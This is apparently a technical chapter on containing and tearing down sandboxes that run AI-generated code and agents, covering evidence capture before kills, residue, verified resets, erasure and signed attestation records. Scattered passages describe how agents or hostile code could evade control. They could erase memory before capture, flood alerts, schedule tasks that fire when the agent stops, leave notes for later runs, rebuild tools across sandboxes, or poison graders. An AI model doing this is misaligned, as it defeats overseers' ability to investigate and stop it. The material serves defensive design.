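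Restoring a snapshot more than once can also cause values that should be unique to repeat. A program usually gets its random numbers from a generator with an internal state, and two machines restored from the same snapshot start with the same state. They may both produce the same identifier, or use the same nonce to encrypt two different messages with the same key. With some common encryption methods, an eavesdropper could then learn about the contents of both messages. The Firecracker project considers it insecure to resume the same state more than once unless something makes these values unique again.

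Virtual machine monitors can now notify a guest that it has been cloned or restored to an earlier state. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever either happens. Firecracker supports it, and Linux has used it since version 5.18 to reseed the kernel's random number generator. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy", presumably because a program can request a random number before the kernel has processed the notification.

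It also doesn't replace values that a program generated before the snapshot. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after each machine has started. Forking a process inside one machine, as DeltaBox does, doesn't change the machine's identifier, so a program with its own random generator would need another signal.

A checkpoint of the cell doesn't capture the cell's effects on other systems. If the sales program has emailed the figures to someone, a memory image may still contain the message, but restoring an earlier checkpoint won't unsend it. The image may not show whether the message arrived, so an investigator needs logs from outside the cell, such as those of the proxy or the mail server, to find out.

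### Storing a captured file under its hash

After copying `summary.json` out of the cell, the controller can store it like this:

```
content hash = SHA-256(summary.json)             4be1...
stored file  = encrypt(summary.json, new key)
storage hash = SHA-256(stored file)              a07c...
location     = captures/a07c...
```

The controller calculates the content hash immediately, because a hash can't reveal changes made before it was calculated. It then encrypts the file with a new key, which it generates outside the cell and keeps apart from the stored files. It hashes the encrypted file and uses that hash as the file's name. The record of the run includes both hashes.

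An auditor doesn't need the key to find the encrypted file by its storage hash and check that nobody has changed it. Someone who is allowed to read the contents can decrypt the file and check the result against the content hash. A memory image can go through the same steps, but the controller should encrypt it while writing it, so that an unencrypted copy never reaches the disk.

Using the content hash as the file's name would save space, because identical files would share a name and the controller would need to store only one. But it would also let anyone who can see the name test guesses about the file's contents. If a file contains only a salary, they can hash every plausible salary until one matches. The content hash in the record carries the same risk, so the controller should restrict access to it or hash the file together with a secret random value. The auditor would then also need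 that value.

Sharing stored data between customers can leak information even if nobody can see the hashes. *SnapShare* (2026) describes an attacker who puts a guess into their own snapshot and measures how long it takes to load. If it loads unusually quickly, another customer probably has the same data stored. Encryption alone doesn't hide the timing difference, so SnapShare keeps customers' private data separate even when it is identical.

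## Capturing evidence before the cell is destroyed

Killing a process is the fastest way to stop it, but it also erases the process's memory and open connections. A controller that responds to an alert by killing the cell may therefore destroy the best evidence of what caused the alert. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) calls this the "forensic shredder effect". Waiting for a capture preserves the evidence but may give dangerous code more time to act.

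Cells are especially prone to losing evidence because they are meant to be destroyed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on AI agents that act outside their instructions, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. It lists collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity as separate practices, but shutting down a single-use cell destroys any uncollected evidence.

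### The race between capture and destruction

Suppose a controller starts a capture and a kill at the same moment. The capture time, `t_C`, is how long it takes to finish a copy of the evidence outside the process. The destruction time, `t_R`, is how long it takes for the evidence to become unavailable. The loss rate is the probability that the capture finishes too late:

```
L = Pr[t_C ≥ t_R]
```

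For example, suppose a capture takes 60 or 100 milliseconds, equally often, and destruction takes 50 or 80. If the two times are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| `t_C` | `t_R` | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 50 ms | lost |
| 60 ms | 80 ms | saved |
| 100 ms | 50 ms | lost |
| 100 ms | 80 ms | lost |

So `L` is 3/4. A faster capture that always took 60 milliseconds would reduce it to 1/2. If the controller instead delays the kill until the capture finishes, `L` falls to zero however slow the capture is, provided nothing else destroys the evidence first.

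Both times are measured from the start of the response, so `L` excludes anything that disappeared before the alert. It also excludes the time needed to move the copy to permanent storage.

Measured capture and kill times are further apart than in this example. Srinivasan and Paramadilok used CRIU to copy a running process with 256 megabytes of memory. The median capture took 65 milliseconds and the fastest of 1,000 took 54.8, while an immediate kill took about 9.

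### How CUSTOS holds the kill

CUSTOS is a design for "zero trust" networks, in which software checks the identity and permissions behind every request. It adds a component called the Forensic Management Point, which receives alerts and determines how much evidence to keep. CUSTOS keeps a short record of every access decision, adds session and connection details for suspicious requests, and captures memory and files for a limited number of high-risk events.

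When the response to an alert would destroy evidence, the Forensic Management Point holds the kill while it captures that evidence. If the capture isn't complete within a time limit, called the capture window, the kill goes ahead anyway. The design puts the timer close to the workload so that a crash of the Forensic Management Point can't delay the kill forever. An operator can set the window to zero where stopping an attack matters more than understanding it.

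To test the order of capture and kill, Srinivasan and Paramadilok planted a secret in the memory of a Docker container. The secret was missing from the captured memory in all 1,000 trials when the capture and the kill signal began together, but present in all 1,000 trials when the signal was sent after the capture finished. Smaller sets of trials gave the same result for containers with up to 8 gigabytes of memory.

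The first result is more informative, because it shows that starting a capture promptly is not enough. The second isn't very surprising, since the kill could not begin until the capture had finished.

### Periodic snapshots as an alternative

A controller could avoid the delay by taking snapshots throughout the run, so it already has one when it needs to kill the cell. Srinivasan and Paramadilok compared this with delaying the kill, using the same attack and the same alerts. They looked for two kinds of evidence: three markers that were in memory from the start, and a network connection to the attacker's server that existed only after the attack opened it.

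| Policy | Markers recovered | Connection recovered | Delay added to the kill | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and kill together | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | none | nothing usable |
| Capture, then kill | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0.140 s | 9.99 MB per event |
| Snapshot every 2 seconds | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | none | 9.35 MB, then 59.2 KB per second |
| Snapshot every second | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | none | 9.35 MB, then 119.7 KB per second |

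When snapshots were taken every two seconds, the last one had typically finished 0.57 seconds before the kill. None of the 2,284 snapshots the researchers kept contained the attacker's connection. More frequent snapshots might catch it, but the researchers didn't record exactly when the connection opened, so the result doesn't show how frequent they would need to be.

Snapshots also interrupt the program. Taking one every two seconds suspended the workload for 4.9% of the time, and taking one every second suspended it for 9.8%. Holding the kill suspended it once, for 0.12 seconds. At the two-second rate, a 60-second run like the sales program's would lose about 3 seconds and produce about 13 megabytes of snapshots. That is acceptable for one run, but every harmless run would also lose this time and produce this much data.

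Periodic snapshots can show how an attack developed, as Goldoni and Stoyanov's checkpoints did. This comparison doesn't measure that advantage. For a high-risk session, it may be worth taking occasional snapshots and also delaying the kill to take a final one.

### Keeping the cell frozen until the copy is safe

A finished capture may still be on the same machine as the cell. That is fine if the controller is going to destroy only the cell. If it is going to delete the whole host, it has to move the capture off the host first, which takes much longer.

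Srinivasan and Paramadilok measured what a program could do during the wait. Their test program wrote repeatedly to a local file, and they compared its activity with what it would have done in an equally long delay without controls.

| When the controller releases the kill | Delay | Reduction in activity |
|---|---|---|
| When the capture finishes | 175 ms | 93.0% |
| When the copy is in permanent storage, with the program resumed after capture | 1,314 ms | 12.2% |
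| When the copy is in permanent storage, with the program frozen throughout | 1,344 ms | 98.1% |

Letting the program resume while the copy is being stored would give an attacker more than a second of nearly normal activity. Keeping the program frozen adds only 30 milliseconds to the delay, so there is little reason to let it resume.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a similar "Deterministic Freeze" for AI agents, which would preserve a halted agent's memory, context and working notes. It leaves the delay and storage overhead to future work, including the harder case of many agents halting at once. The CUSTOS measurements give a rough idea of the overhead for one container, but not for hundreds sharing a disk.

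### Slower ways of ending a container

Some ways of ending a container are slow enough for a capture to finish without a hold. Kubernetes, for example, can evict a container by force or give it a grace period to exit.

| Method | Time until the memory is gone | Memory evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | 9 ms | always |
| Request to exit, with a program that complies | 10 ms | always |
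| Kubernetes forced eviction | 2.1 s | never |
| Container stop that runs to its 10-second limit | 10 s | never |
| Kubernetes eviction that runs to its 30-second limit | 30 s | never |

The last column assumes a capture of at most 75 milliseconds. Capturing a process with 8 gigabytes of memory took about 1.2 seconds, which is still short enough to finish during a forced eviction. On a managed cloud cluster, forced deletion and three other common ways of removing a container each took between 2.1 and 2.2 seconds.

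During a forced eviction, Kubernetes removes its own entry for the container before the memory is freed, which can leave time to capture it. In 30 complete runs of CUSTOS on a small Kubernetes cluster, the capture took about 67 milliseconds and always finished in time. However, the target was a process that CUSTOS controlled directly, because the cluster's checkpoint interface did not expose the container's memory. The managed cluster did not allow this kind of checkpoint.

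A grace period is unreliable when the code may be hostile. A 30-second limit is only a maximum, and the program can exit within milliseconds of receiving a shutdown request. The controller should therefore freeze the cell before sending the code any request.

### When holding the kill does not help

A hold delays only the controller's own kill, so hostile code can still destroy evidence if it notices that someone is watching. In Srinivasan and Paramadilok's tests, a program overwrote its memory in about 3 milliseconds or exited in about 7, so the 65-millisecond capture was too late every time. A slower overwrite written in Python took about 67 milliseconds, so the capture might sometimes finish first.

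The kernel can also kill a process without going through the controller. In tests, a small program loaded into the kernel sent the kill signal during the attacker's own system call, typically in less than a microsecond. CUSTOS had no opportunity to hold the signal.

Ordinary sandbox settings can also destroy evidence. A seccomp filter can be set to kill a process that makes a forbidden system call, and Linux may kill a process that exceeds its memory limit. Hostile code could break either rule on purpose to make the kernel erase its memory. Where evidence matters, it is better for the filter to refuse the call and alert the controller. A microVM also helps, because a process killed by the guest kernel may leave data in the guest's memory, which the host can still capture.

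Even a capture that works properly can miss evidence if it runs at the wrong moment. In another test, two security monitors each triggered captures in 1,000 attacks. Captures triggered by Falco, which watches system calls, contained the attacker's open connection every time. Captures triggered by Suricata, which watches network traffic, contained it on the first attempt in 763 attacks. The other 237 captures worked properly, so the connection presumably wasn't open when they ran.

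An attacker can also use up the capture budget by causing false alarms. CUSTOS allows an average of one full memory capture every 20 seconds. In a simulated flood of alerts, it captured memory for only 1.5% of real incidents from one dataset and 10.2% from another. Giving each user identity its own share of the budget raised these rates to 66.7% and 80.6%, though an attacker with many identities could still crowd out the others. A controller for AI-generated code should probably set the limit per customer, since one customer may start thousands of cells.

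The short record of each access decision survives all of these attacks if it has already reached storage outside the workload. Writing this record reduced the request-checking system's throughput by 1.9 to 3.0% when the policy software ran in the same process.

### What carries over to AI-generated code

Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested synthetic cloud workloads, none of them written by an AI model. The ordering should still apply to AI-generated code, because killing a program erases its memory regardless of who wrote it. The exact times will differ, since a full microVM snapshot, for example, can take around a second and would need a longer capture window.

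AI systems also leave evidence in more places. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes lasting records, such as logs, from evidence that usually disappears quickly, such as the text assembled for the model at each step (its context window), network traffic in transit and the model's internal calculations. The paper recommends collecting the shortest-lived evidence first.

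How much of this evidence a kill destroys depends on where the agent runs. If only the generated program is in the cell, the controller already has its code, and the prompt and conversation are stored elsewhere. If the whole agent is in the cell, the latest part of its conversation may exist only in the cell's memory. In both cases, the model usually runs on the provider's servers, where the controller can't capture its internal calculations.

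A simple program is also easier to investigate after a kill. The sales program should do the same thing when rerun with the same input, so losing its memory matters less. An agent may take different steps the second time, because the model's output is partly random and its provider can update the model without notice. Capturing memory is therefore more valuable for agent sessions than for short scripts.

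### TenonAgent's ordered teardown

*TenonAgent* destroys an idle sandbox only when it can rebuild it, because a mistake would lose an agent's work. Its controller follows four steps:

1. It stops sending the agent new actions and checks that nothing needed later exists only in memory.
2. It exports the files in the agent's permanent folders to lasting storage.
3. It commits a recovery record, which identifies the workflow, the saved files and the base environment needed to rebuild the sandbox.
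4. Only then does it destroy the sandbox.

If anything fails before the recovery record is committed, the controller cancels the teardown and keeps the sandbox. Once the sandbox is destroyed, it can only be rebuilt from the record. If rebuilding fails, the controller blocks the agent and tries again, so the agent can't continue with some of its files missing.

In live tests, 93.4% of the points between actions on software tasks and all of those on scientific tasks met the conditions for a safe teardown. Removing and rebuilding a sandbox took about 2 seconds on average for software tasks and 4 for scientific ones.

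The same order works for evidence, with the capture replacing the exported files and a note of its hashes replacing the recovery record, but the failure rule needs more care. TenonAgent keeps the sandbox if saving fails, while CUSTOS lets the kill proceed when its window expires. TenonAgent's rule suits a cooperative agent whose work is valuable, but hostile code could avoid destruction by making every capture fail. A controller that keeps such a cell should keep it frozen and disconnected and set a date for deleting it.

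### Freezing, disconnecting or killing

| Response | What it stops | What it can lose | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the cell, then capture it | everything the code is doing in the cell | little, if the freeze works | one suspicious cell that the controller still controls |
| Cut the network and credentials first | access to other systems | live connections, and memory if the code notices and erases it | several cells may be involved, or nobody knows which one is compromised |
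| Kill at once | everything the code is doing in the cell | memory, connections and any files held only in memory | the evidence has little value, or freezing has failed |

Freezing is usually the best response to a single suspicious cell. Like killing, it stops the code from deleting files or sending data, and the controller can still kill the cell afterward. As with any halt, the controller should also close the cell's connections and revoke its credentials.

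Disconnecting first makes more sense when the source of the problem is unclear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers malicious behaviour that could be hidden in an agent's model, memory, plugins or other software. It recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only before looking for the cause. These steps limit the damage even when the trigger is unknown. Investigators can then preserve the external logs and record hashes of the agent's components.

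The main drawback of cutting the connections is that the code keeps running and may notice the loss. If the controller resets the connections, it may also erase the evidence of who was at the other end. Saving the proxy's list of connections first preserves some of that evidence.

Killing the cell immediately is reasonable for a buggy script that has timed out, especially if someone can rerun it. It is also the fallback when a cell fails to freeze and is doing damage. If hostile code may have taken over the host's kernel, neither freezing nor killing the cell is reliable, because that kernel carries out both. The controller must then isolate the whole host from outside.

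*Tracekit Box* offers two of these responses. A "hold" pauses the microVM and a "quarantine" kills it. Both close the network as soon as they begin. Files outside the agent's project folder exist only in the microVM's memory, so a quarantine erases them. After the first minute of a run, the controller normally checks for these orders every 15 seconds, but it checks immediately after a decision linked to an incident. A wait of up to 15 seconds could matter far more than the fraction of a second a capture takes.

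During a safety test, evaluators may want to let a run continue to see what an agent does after it breaks a rule. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, would allow this inside a second, independent boundary. The run must stop if that outer boundary is threatened, the test reaches a preset limit, or the evaluators can no longer monitor it properly.

Lu also warns that stopping an agent can set off further activity. An agent might have set up another program to start a task if the agent stops sending it a regular signal. Freezing the agent would also interrupt that signal, and cutting off its network access might. The controller should therefore keep a list of everything the agent has started or scheduled, and disable any such task before stopping the agent.

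There is little time to weigh these choices during an incident, so the sandbox profile should include them from the start. For an agent session, it might say:

```
on time-out:      freeze, save files, destroy
on alert:         freeze, cut network, save memory and files, destroy
capture window:   5 seconds
if capture fails: keep frozen for 24 hours, then destroy
```

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, would have the operator sign and publish a similar statement before the system starts. The statement lists which channels the operator will record and how long the evidence will be kept. An investigator who later finds no memory image can tell whether the operator never planned to keep one or it has gone missing.

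## Destroying the cell and checking what survives

Once the capture is safe, the controller can destroy the cell. This may take only one command, but that command runs several steps, each of which can leave residue.

| Step | What the controller does | Residue it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End all processes | kills everything running in the cell, including background programs | a process outside the group it kills; a job scheduled on another machine |
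| 2. Revoke credentials | cancels every key and login it gave the cell | new keys or accounts that the code created |
| 3. Detach the network and shared folders | closes connections and disconnects the folders | requests already on their way; files written to a host folder |
| 4. Delete the writable layer | deletes the container's top layer or the virtual disk | package caches, separate storage volumes, logs kept elsewhere |
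| 5. Release memory | returns the cell's memory to the host | memory that the host has moved to disk; old snapshots |
| 6. Erase encryption keys | overwrites the keys to the cell's storage | copies of the keys in backups |
| 7. Confirm absence | searches for anything that still carries the cell's identifier | anything without that identifier |

Processes are stopped first because a live one could recreate files or request new credentials. Erasing the keys makes an encrypted disk unreadable even if step 4 fails.

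A strict profile makes all this easier. The sales program has no network access, credentials or child processes, so most of the right-hand column doesn't apply to it. An agent that has worked for hours with internet access could leave residue at every step.

### Processes and cells that keep running

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to run sandboxes for training coding agents. The service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, enough for even rare clean-up failures to accumulate.

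A controller can kill a Linux process group, a set of related processes, with one signal, but a child process that has started its own session is no longer in the group and can keep running. An older version of Sandman left up to two child processes running after a time-out. The newer version cleaned up completely in seven of eight test scenarios. In the eighth, a child process had started its own session, but a later check found and killed it. Shutting down a whole microVM avoids this problem because it stops every process inside.

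A whole sandbox can also outlive the program that requested it. If that program times out and retries, it may end up with an extra sandbox, as in Mainbrella's lost-reply problem. In one stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the cluster's final clean-up. Sandman now tracks each request until it finishes, even if the caller has gone, and retries each deletion until the cluster confirms it.

Sometimes the cluster reports an error after it has already created the sandbox. Sandman then looks the sandbox up by name, but deletes it only if it carries the identifier of the original request. When Yan and colleagues tried a version that deleted the named sandbox after any error, it removed another owner's sandbox in all 40 trials of a name conflict.

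Yan and colleagues also cancelled requests at random on four systems. Sandman and agent-sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager, left nothing behind. OpenSandbox left 191 of 215 cancelled sandboxes running, and CubeSandbox left all 19 running. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenSandbox, because the test let its sandboxes live for four hours instead of the default ten minutes. Yan and colleagues had also spent more effort tuning their own system.

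Sandman does not regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so it could miss leaks with causes nobody has thought of. A careful design would compare the controller's list of live cells with what the host is running.

### State outside the disposable layer

Deleting the writable layer removes only what is in it. Avina, Hariprasad and Chaudhary (2025), in *pokiSEC*, model what can survive. Their sandbox runs malware in a Windows virtual machine inside a Docker container, and stopping the container deletes its writable layer. They approximate the probability that something persists as:

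```
Pr[persist] ≈ Pr[externalized state] × Pr[re-attachment]
```

Externalized state is anything the malware writes outside the disposable layer, such as a file in a shared host folder. Re-attachment presumably means that a later run, or some other program, uses that state. Suppose 1 run in 20 writes to a shared folder, and a later cell uses that folder half the time. The probability of persistence is then 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%.

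The formula suggests two remedies. The controller can give the cell no shared folders, or only read-only ones, as Avina and colleagues recommend. It can also avoid reattaching a folder from one run in the next. Avina and colleagues offer the model as a guide to choosing settings, and its probabilities would be hard to measure.

The formula works best for files that do nothing until someone uses them. If the code has scheduled a job on another server, that job will run without re-attachment. The second factor is then effectively 1, and only preventing or cancelling the job will help.

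### Resetting a sandbox instead of destroying it

Creating a new sandbox takes time, so some operators clean the old one and reuse it. Yan and colleagues measured a median creation time of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the task's image (its packaged files and software) and 17.4 seconds when it had to download the image.

A common way to clean up is to restore the project's files with Git, the version-control tool. Dong and colleagues note that the agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands do this. Git doesn't end background processes or restore packages installed outside the project. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of how coding agents cope with an environment that an earlier agent has used, leaves that agent's code, tests and notes in place. The later agent may also be able to read traces such as the earlier agent's shell history (the commands it typed). It could follow the notes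 without knowing that another agent wrote them.

A program that still has an old document open could also save stale contents into the next session. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system for training agents that use desktop software, therefore stops sending input to the old session, waits for its pending saves and background work to finish, and makes sure no open file carries over. It runs readiness checks before the next session begins.

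Sandman checks its grading sandboxes, which run tests on an agent's code, more thoroughly before reusing them. When it creates a sandbox, it records a baseline of the kinds of things that earlier gradings had changed: the repository, installed packages, certain system and home folders, environment variables, the time zone and running processes. After each grading, it compares the sandbox with the baseline, then either undoes the differences or deletes the sandbox.

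To test this, Yan and colleagues combined real code changes with deliberately planted residue. They ran 787 gradings on 86 tasks with each method.

| Method | Gradings | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reset | 787 | 64 |
| Reuse after checking the baseline | 787 | 0 |

The 64 errors included all 60 gradings that followed a deliberate poisoning of the sandbox, so plain reset is clearly inadequate when the previous code may have tampered with the tests. The finding of zero errors is less conclusive, because with only 86 tasks the true error rate could be as high as 3.4% per task.

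By default, the check leaves out shared memory and files deep inside installed packages, and it ignores some kinds of file permission. If a sandbox was faulty when Sandman recorded the baseline, restoring the baseline brings back the fault. The checking program runs inside the sandbox, where the generated code has administrator rights, so hostile code could presumably interfere with it.

It is also unclear whether ordinary training needs the check. In a separate comparison without planted residue, 3,642 of 3,646 gradings in reused sandboxes agreed with a second grading. Three of the four disagreements came from one faulty sandbox, and the fourth came from an unreliable test.

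Checking is fairly fast. Recording the baseline took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and the median check took 0.23 to 0.51 seconds. How often Sandman had to switch to a new sandbox depended heavily on the tasks. It did so after 8 of 64,199 checks on one set of tasks, but after 593 of 2,505 on another, where the tests often rebuilt files.

Reusing sandboxes reduced the number created per grading by 29%, but the reused ones sat idle between jobs. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads, creating each sandbox on demand used the least total sandbox time. Sandman now creates a fresh sandbox by default, which is also safer for code that may be hostile.

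### Effects that arrive late or happen elsewhere

A fresh cell can still inherit something from an earlier one through an outside service. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) lists ten kinds of effect that an agent's tools can have, and finds that six survive a full reset of the agent's context. These six are committing files to a repository, changing an external service, publishing something, sending a message, scheduling the agent's next run and starting another agent. Destroying the cell also removes any commits, schedules and new agents that exist only inside it, but published posts and delivered messages remain.

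The controller has limited power over such effects because the service's owner controls the data. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the data only through the service's interface. The controller can request that the service delete a post, but can't delete every reader's copy.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a project for training agents on phones, deliberately accepts some residue from earlier runs. A complete reset takes several minutes, so the system usually returns to the home screen and only occasionally does a hard reset. Learning to cope with the residue may make the agent more robust. This policy would be bad for safety tests, where each run should start clean.

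*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes how residue crossed between cells in two of the summer's incidents. In a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent left instructions and files that later test runs found and used. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent used public services to rebuild its tools across a series of short-lived sandboxes.

A reset can also fail because of timing. Casheekar and Tangirala built a small simulation in which run A asks a shared service to change a value, and the change takes effect 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. Run B then starts with fresh files but uses the same service. A's change altered the value scored in B in all 150 pairs with a delay and in none of the 50 without one. It never did when each run had its own values in the service or when the evaluators used a verified reset.

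A verified reset waits until A's operation has finished, failed or been permanently cancelled, then restores the old value and checks it. If it restored the value too early, the late change could overwrite it. The simulation shows how the problem arises, but its delays were artificial, so the 150 pairs can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Casheekar and Tangirala also read the public documentation of ten suites for testing AI agents, including SWE-bench and OSWorld, to see what it specified.

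| Subject | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting state, or keeping it on purpose | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work still unfinished when the run stops | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence that runs can count as separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the ten suites explain how they reset the environment, but none gives a full rule for processes and requests that are still active. One reviewer coded the documents, the suites were not a random sample, and the developers may have unpublished safeguards. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a newer suite, describes in more detail how it separates episodes. Each episode has a new session, environment and workspace, and the suite removes the workspace afterward. The server may keep the AI model loaded, but it keeps no conversation from earlier episodes.

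Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" to track unfinished work. Whenever an action starts something that could outlast the run, the evaluator records which system is responsible, an identifier for the job, its status at the end of the run and how it might affect another run. The evaluator can later use the identifier to check whether the job has finished. A controller could use this record as the list of started and scheduled tasks that Lu recommends keeping. But an empty list is weak evidence that no jobs remain, because hostile code may start jobs that the recording software doesn't notice.

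### Erasing what is on the disk

Deleting a file usually removes only the file system's link to it. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage via SGX* (Li and Ni, 2023) explains that the contents stay on the disk, where a recovery tool may find them. The controller's report that a file was deleted may therefore mean only that the file no longer appears in a folder.

The usual terms for stronger erasure come from the US standards agency NIST. Its current guidance is the second revision of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 edition. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines three methods:

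| Method | What it achieves | Use for a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | protects against simple recovery through the normal interface, for example by overwriting | may miss old copies elsewhere on the physical drive |
| Purge | makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and may leave the drive usable | usually possible only by erasing keys |
| Destroy | makes recovery equally infeasible and ruins the drive | not applicable to virtual storage |

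Destroying a cell doesn't meet NIST's definition of "destroy", because the physical drive still holds other people's data. Overwriting the cell's files is also unreliable on flash drives, which have spare storage that ordinary commands can't reach. The draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, which adds very little protection.

For cloud storage, the draft suggests that cryptographic erase may be the only workable way to purge data. The controller encrypts everything before storing it and purges the data by erasing the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk. According to Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage*, Google Cloud began relying entirely on this method in November 2025.

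It works only if the encryption was on before any sensitive data reached the disk, and if no usable copy of the key remains. Suppose the controller protects a cell's disk like this:

```
stored disk = encrypt(disk, K)
stored key  = encrypt(K, W)
```

`K` is the cell's key, and `W` is a master key that protects the keys of many cells. When the cell ends, the controller erases `K` from memory and deletes the stored key. If a backup included the stored key, anyone with that backup and `W` can recover `K` and read the disk. Erasing `W` would prevent this, but it would also make every other cell's disk unreadable. It is simpler to keep the keys of short-lived cells out of backups.

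NIST (2025) lists fuller advice on cryptographic erase among the changes in the final version, including when it may be acceptable to use keys managed outside the storage device. This advice is relevant to cells because a cell's key should be kept with the controller, not on the cell's disk.

### What anyone can prove about deletion

After erasing the key, the controller can sign a notice that it has done so. The signature shows only whose key signed the notice, not that the deletion worked or that nobody had copied the data beforehand.

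A better signature wouldn't fix this. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) points out that a server can't prove it kept no backup, because copying ordinary data leaves no trace. A dishonest server could copy a file elsewhere, delete the original, and then produce any evidence that an honest server could.

Trusted hardware allows a narrower claim, that the key to an encrypted file was erased. Li and Ni propose SevDel, in which a cloud server creates an enclave (a protected area of memory in an Intel processor) for each file. The file's encryption key stays in the enclave, and destroying the enclave erases the key. The owner can also check random samples to confirm that the server encrypted the file. But the server receives the file before encrypting it, so the scheme still assumes that the provider didn't keep an unencrypted copy. The provider has a financial reason to behave, because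 it loses a deposit if the encrypted file leaks.

Quantum certified deletion avoids the copying problem by storing data in quantum bits. A quantum bit can hold a value in one of two incompatible ways, and reading it the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys the value. In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's scheme, the user stores the message one way and mixes in "trap bits" stored the other way. To delete the message, the server reads every bit the way the trap bits are stored and announces the results. This destroys the message, while the trap bits give the values the user expects.

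A server that had read the message earlier would probably have disturbed some trap bits. If it disturbed `k` of them, its chance of passing the check is 1 in `2^k`, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten. A server that reads only one bit of a long message will usually pass, so this scheme offers only partial security. The more recent *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) constructs encryption schemes whose deletion certificates anyone can check.

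None of this is much use for an execution cell today. The sales program has to read `sales.csv` as ordinary data, and it could then copy that data. Even with quantum encryption, a dishonest receiver can read the secret first and still produce a valid certificate, according to *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025). So a user has to trust the controller, limit where the data can go and check as many of those places as possible.

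### The copy kept on purpose

The captured copy survives destruction by design, and it may be the most sensitive thing left. A memory image can hold everything the cell's owner wanted erased. It therefore needs rules of its own, which the operator might write like this:

```
summary.json:   the user; until the user deletes it
event log:      auditors; 1 year
memory image:   two named investigators; 30 days
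legal hold:     suspends all of these deletion dates
```

These periods are only examples. The NIST draft strongly advises system owners to consult the people responsible for privacy and records before erasing anything. A controller that destroys thousands of cells a day can't pause for a consultation each time, so the operator has to settle privacy and record-keeping questions before the runs begin.

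Access rules should cover the key as well as the file. Someone who runs the storage system needs to move and delete encrypted images, but doesn't need to read them. The operator should also log each use of the key. If an investigator decrypts a memory image on a laptop, the laptop holds another copy that the 30-day limit won't remove. It is better to examine the image in a new cell with no network access and destroy that cell afterward.

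When the time is up, the operator can delete the image and erase its key. Each capture has its own key, so the others remain readable. The draft recommends a separate policy for backups of data and keys, which could otherwise outlast the originals by years. The hashes can stay in the run's record. If a copy of the image is found later, an investigator can use them to identify it and the run it came from.

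## What the attestation record contains and how it is signed

For the sales program, the attestation record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
entry:          run, format 1
run id:         r-20417
nonce:          91f3...
program:        c25d...
image:          0b8e...
profile:        7c1e...
input:          sales.csv, e6a9...
output:         summary.json, 4be1...
isolation:      microVM; monitor 3fa2...; all limits confirmed
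started:        2026-12-01T09:14:02Z
ended:          2026-12-01T09:14:05Z
exit reason:    program finished
last log hash:  5d70...
captures:       a07c...
destruction:    due by 2026-12-01T09:24:05Z
signer:         controller-key-3
signature:      f80b...
```

The image is the packaged operating system, Python and libraries that the cell started from. The value after "captures" is the hash of the encrypted copy of `summary.json`. If the controller had also saved the cell's memory to a file, the hash of that file would be listed under "captures" too.

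### What each field is for

The conclusions in this table hold only if the controller was honest and working properly, and nobody had stolen its key.

| Field | What a verifier can conclude | What someone could do if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | which run the record describes | use one good record as evidence for several runs |
| Nonce | the controller signed after the verifier chose the nonce | pass off the record of an old, harmless run as new |
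| Program hash | which program the controller started | show the auditor a harmless program in place of the real one |
| Image hash | which libraries the program ran with | hide a tampered library that changed the results |
| Profile hash | which limits the controller was told to apply | claim after an incident that the limits had been stricter |
| Input hash | which version of `sales.csv` the program received | attribute the result to different data |
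| Output hash | which version of `summary.json` the controller captured | edit the figures afterward |
| Isolation | which boundary the cell had, and whether its limits took effect | describe a run in an ordinary process as a microVM run |
| Start and end times | how long the run took by the controller's clock | hide a run that exceeded its time limit |
| Exit reason | whether the program finished, crashed or was still running at the limit | present half-finished output as complete |
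| Last log hash | which log belongs to the run, and where it ended | remove the last entries from the log |
| Capture hashes | which stored files came from the run | replace a memory image with a clean one |
| Destruction status | whether to expect a further entry, and by when | leave the cell running and let people assume it is gone |
| Signer | which trusted key should match the signature | pass off a record from a test controller as one from production |

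The nonce works only if a verifier supplies it before the controller signs. An auditor who arrives months later can't do that, so this field will be empty for many runs.

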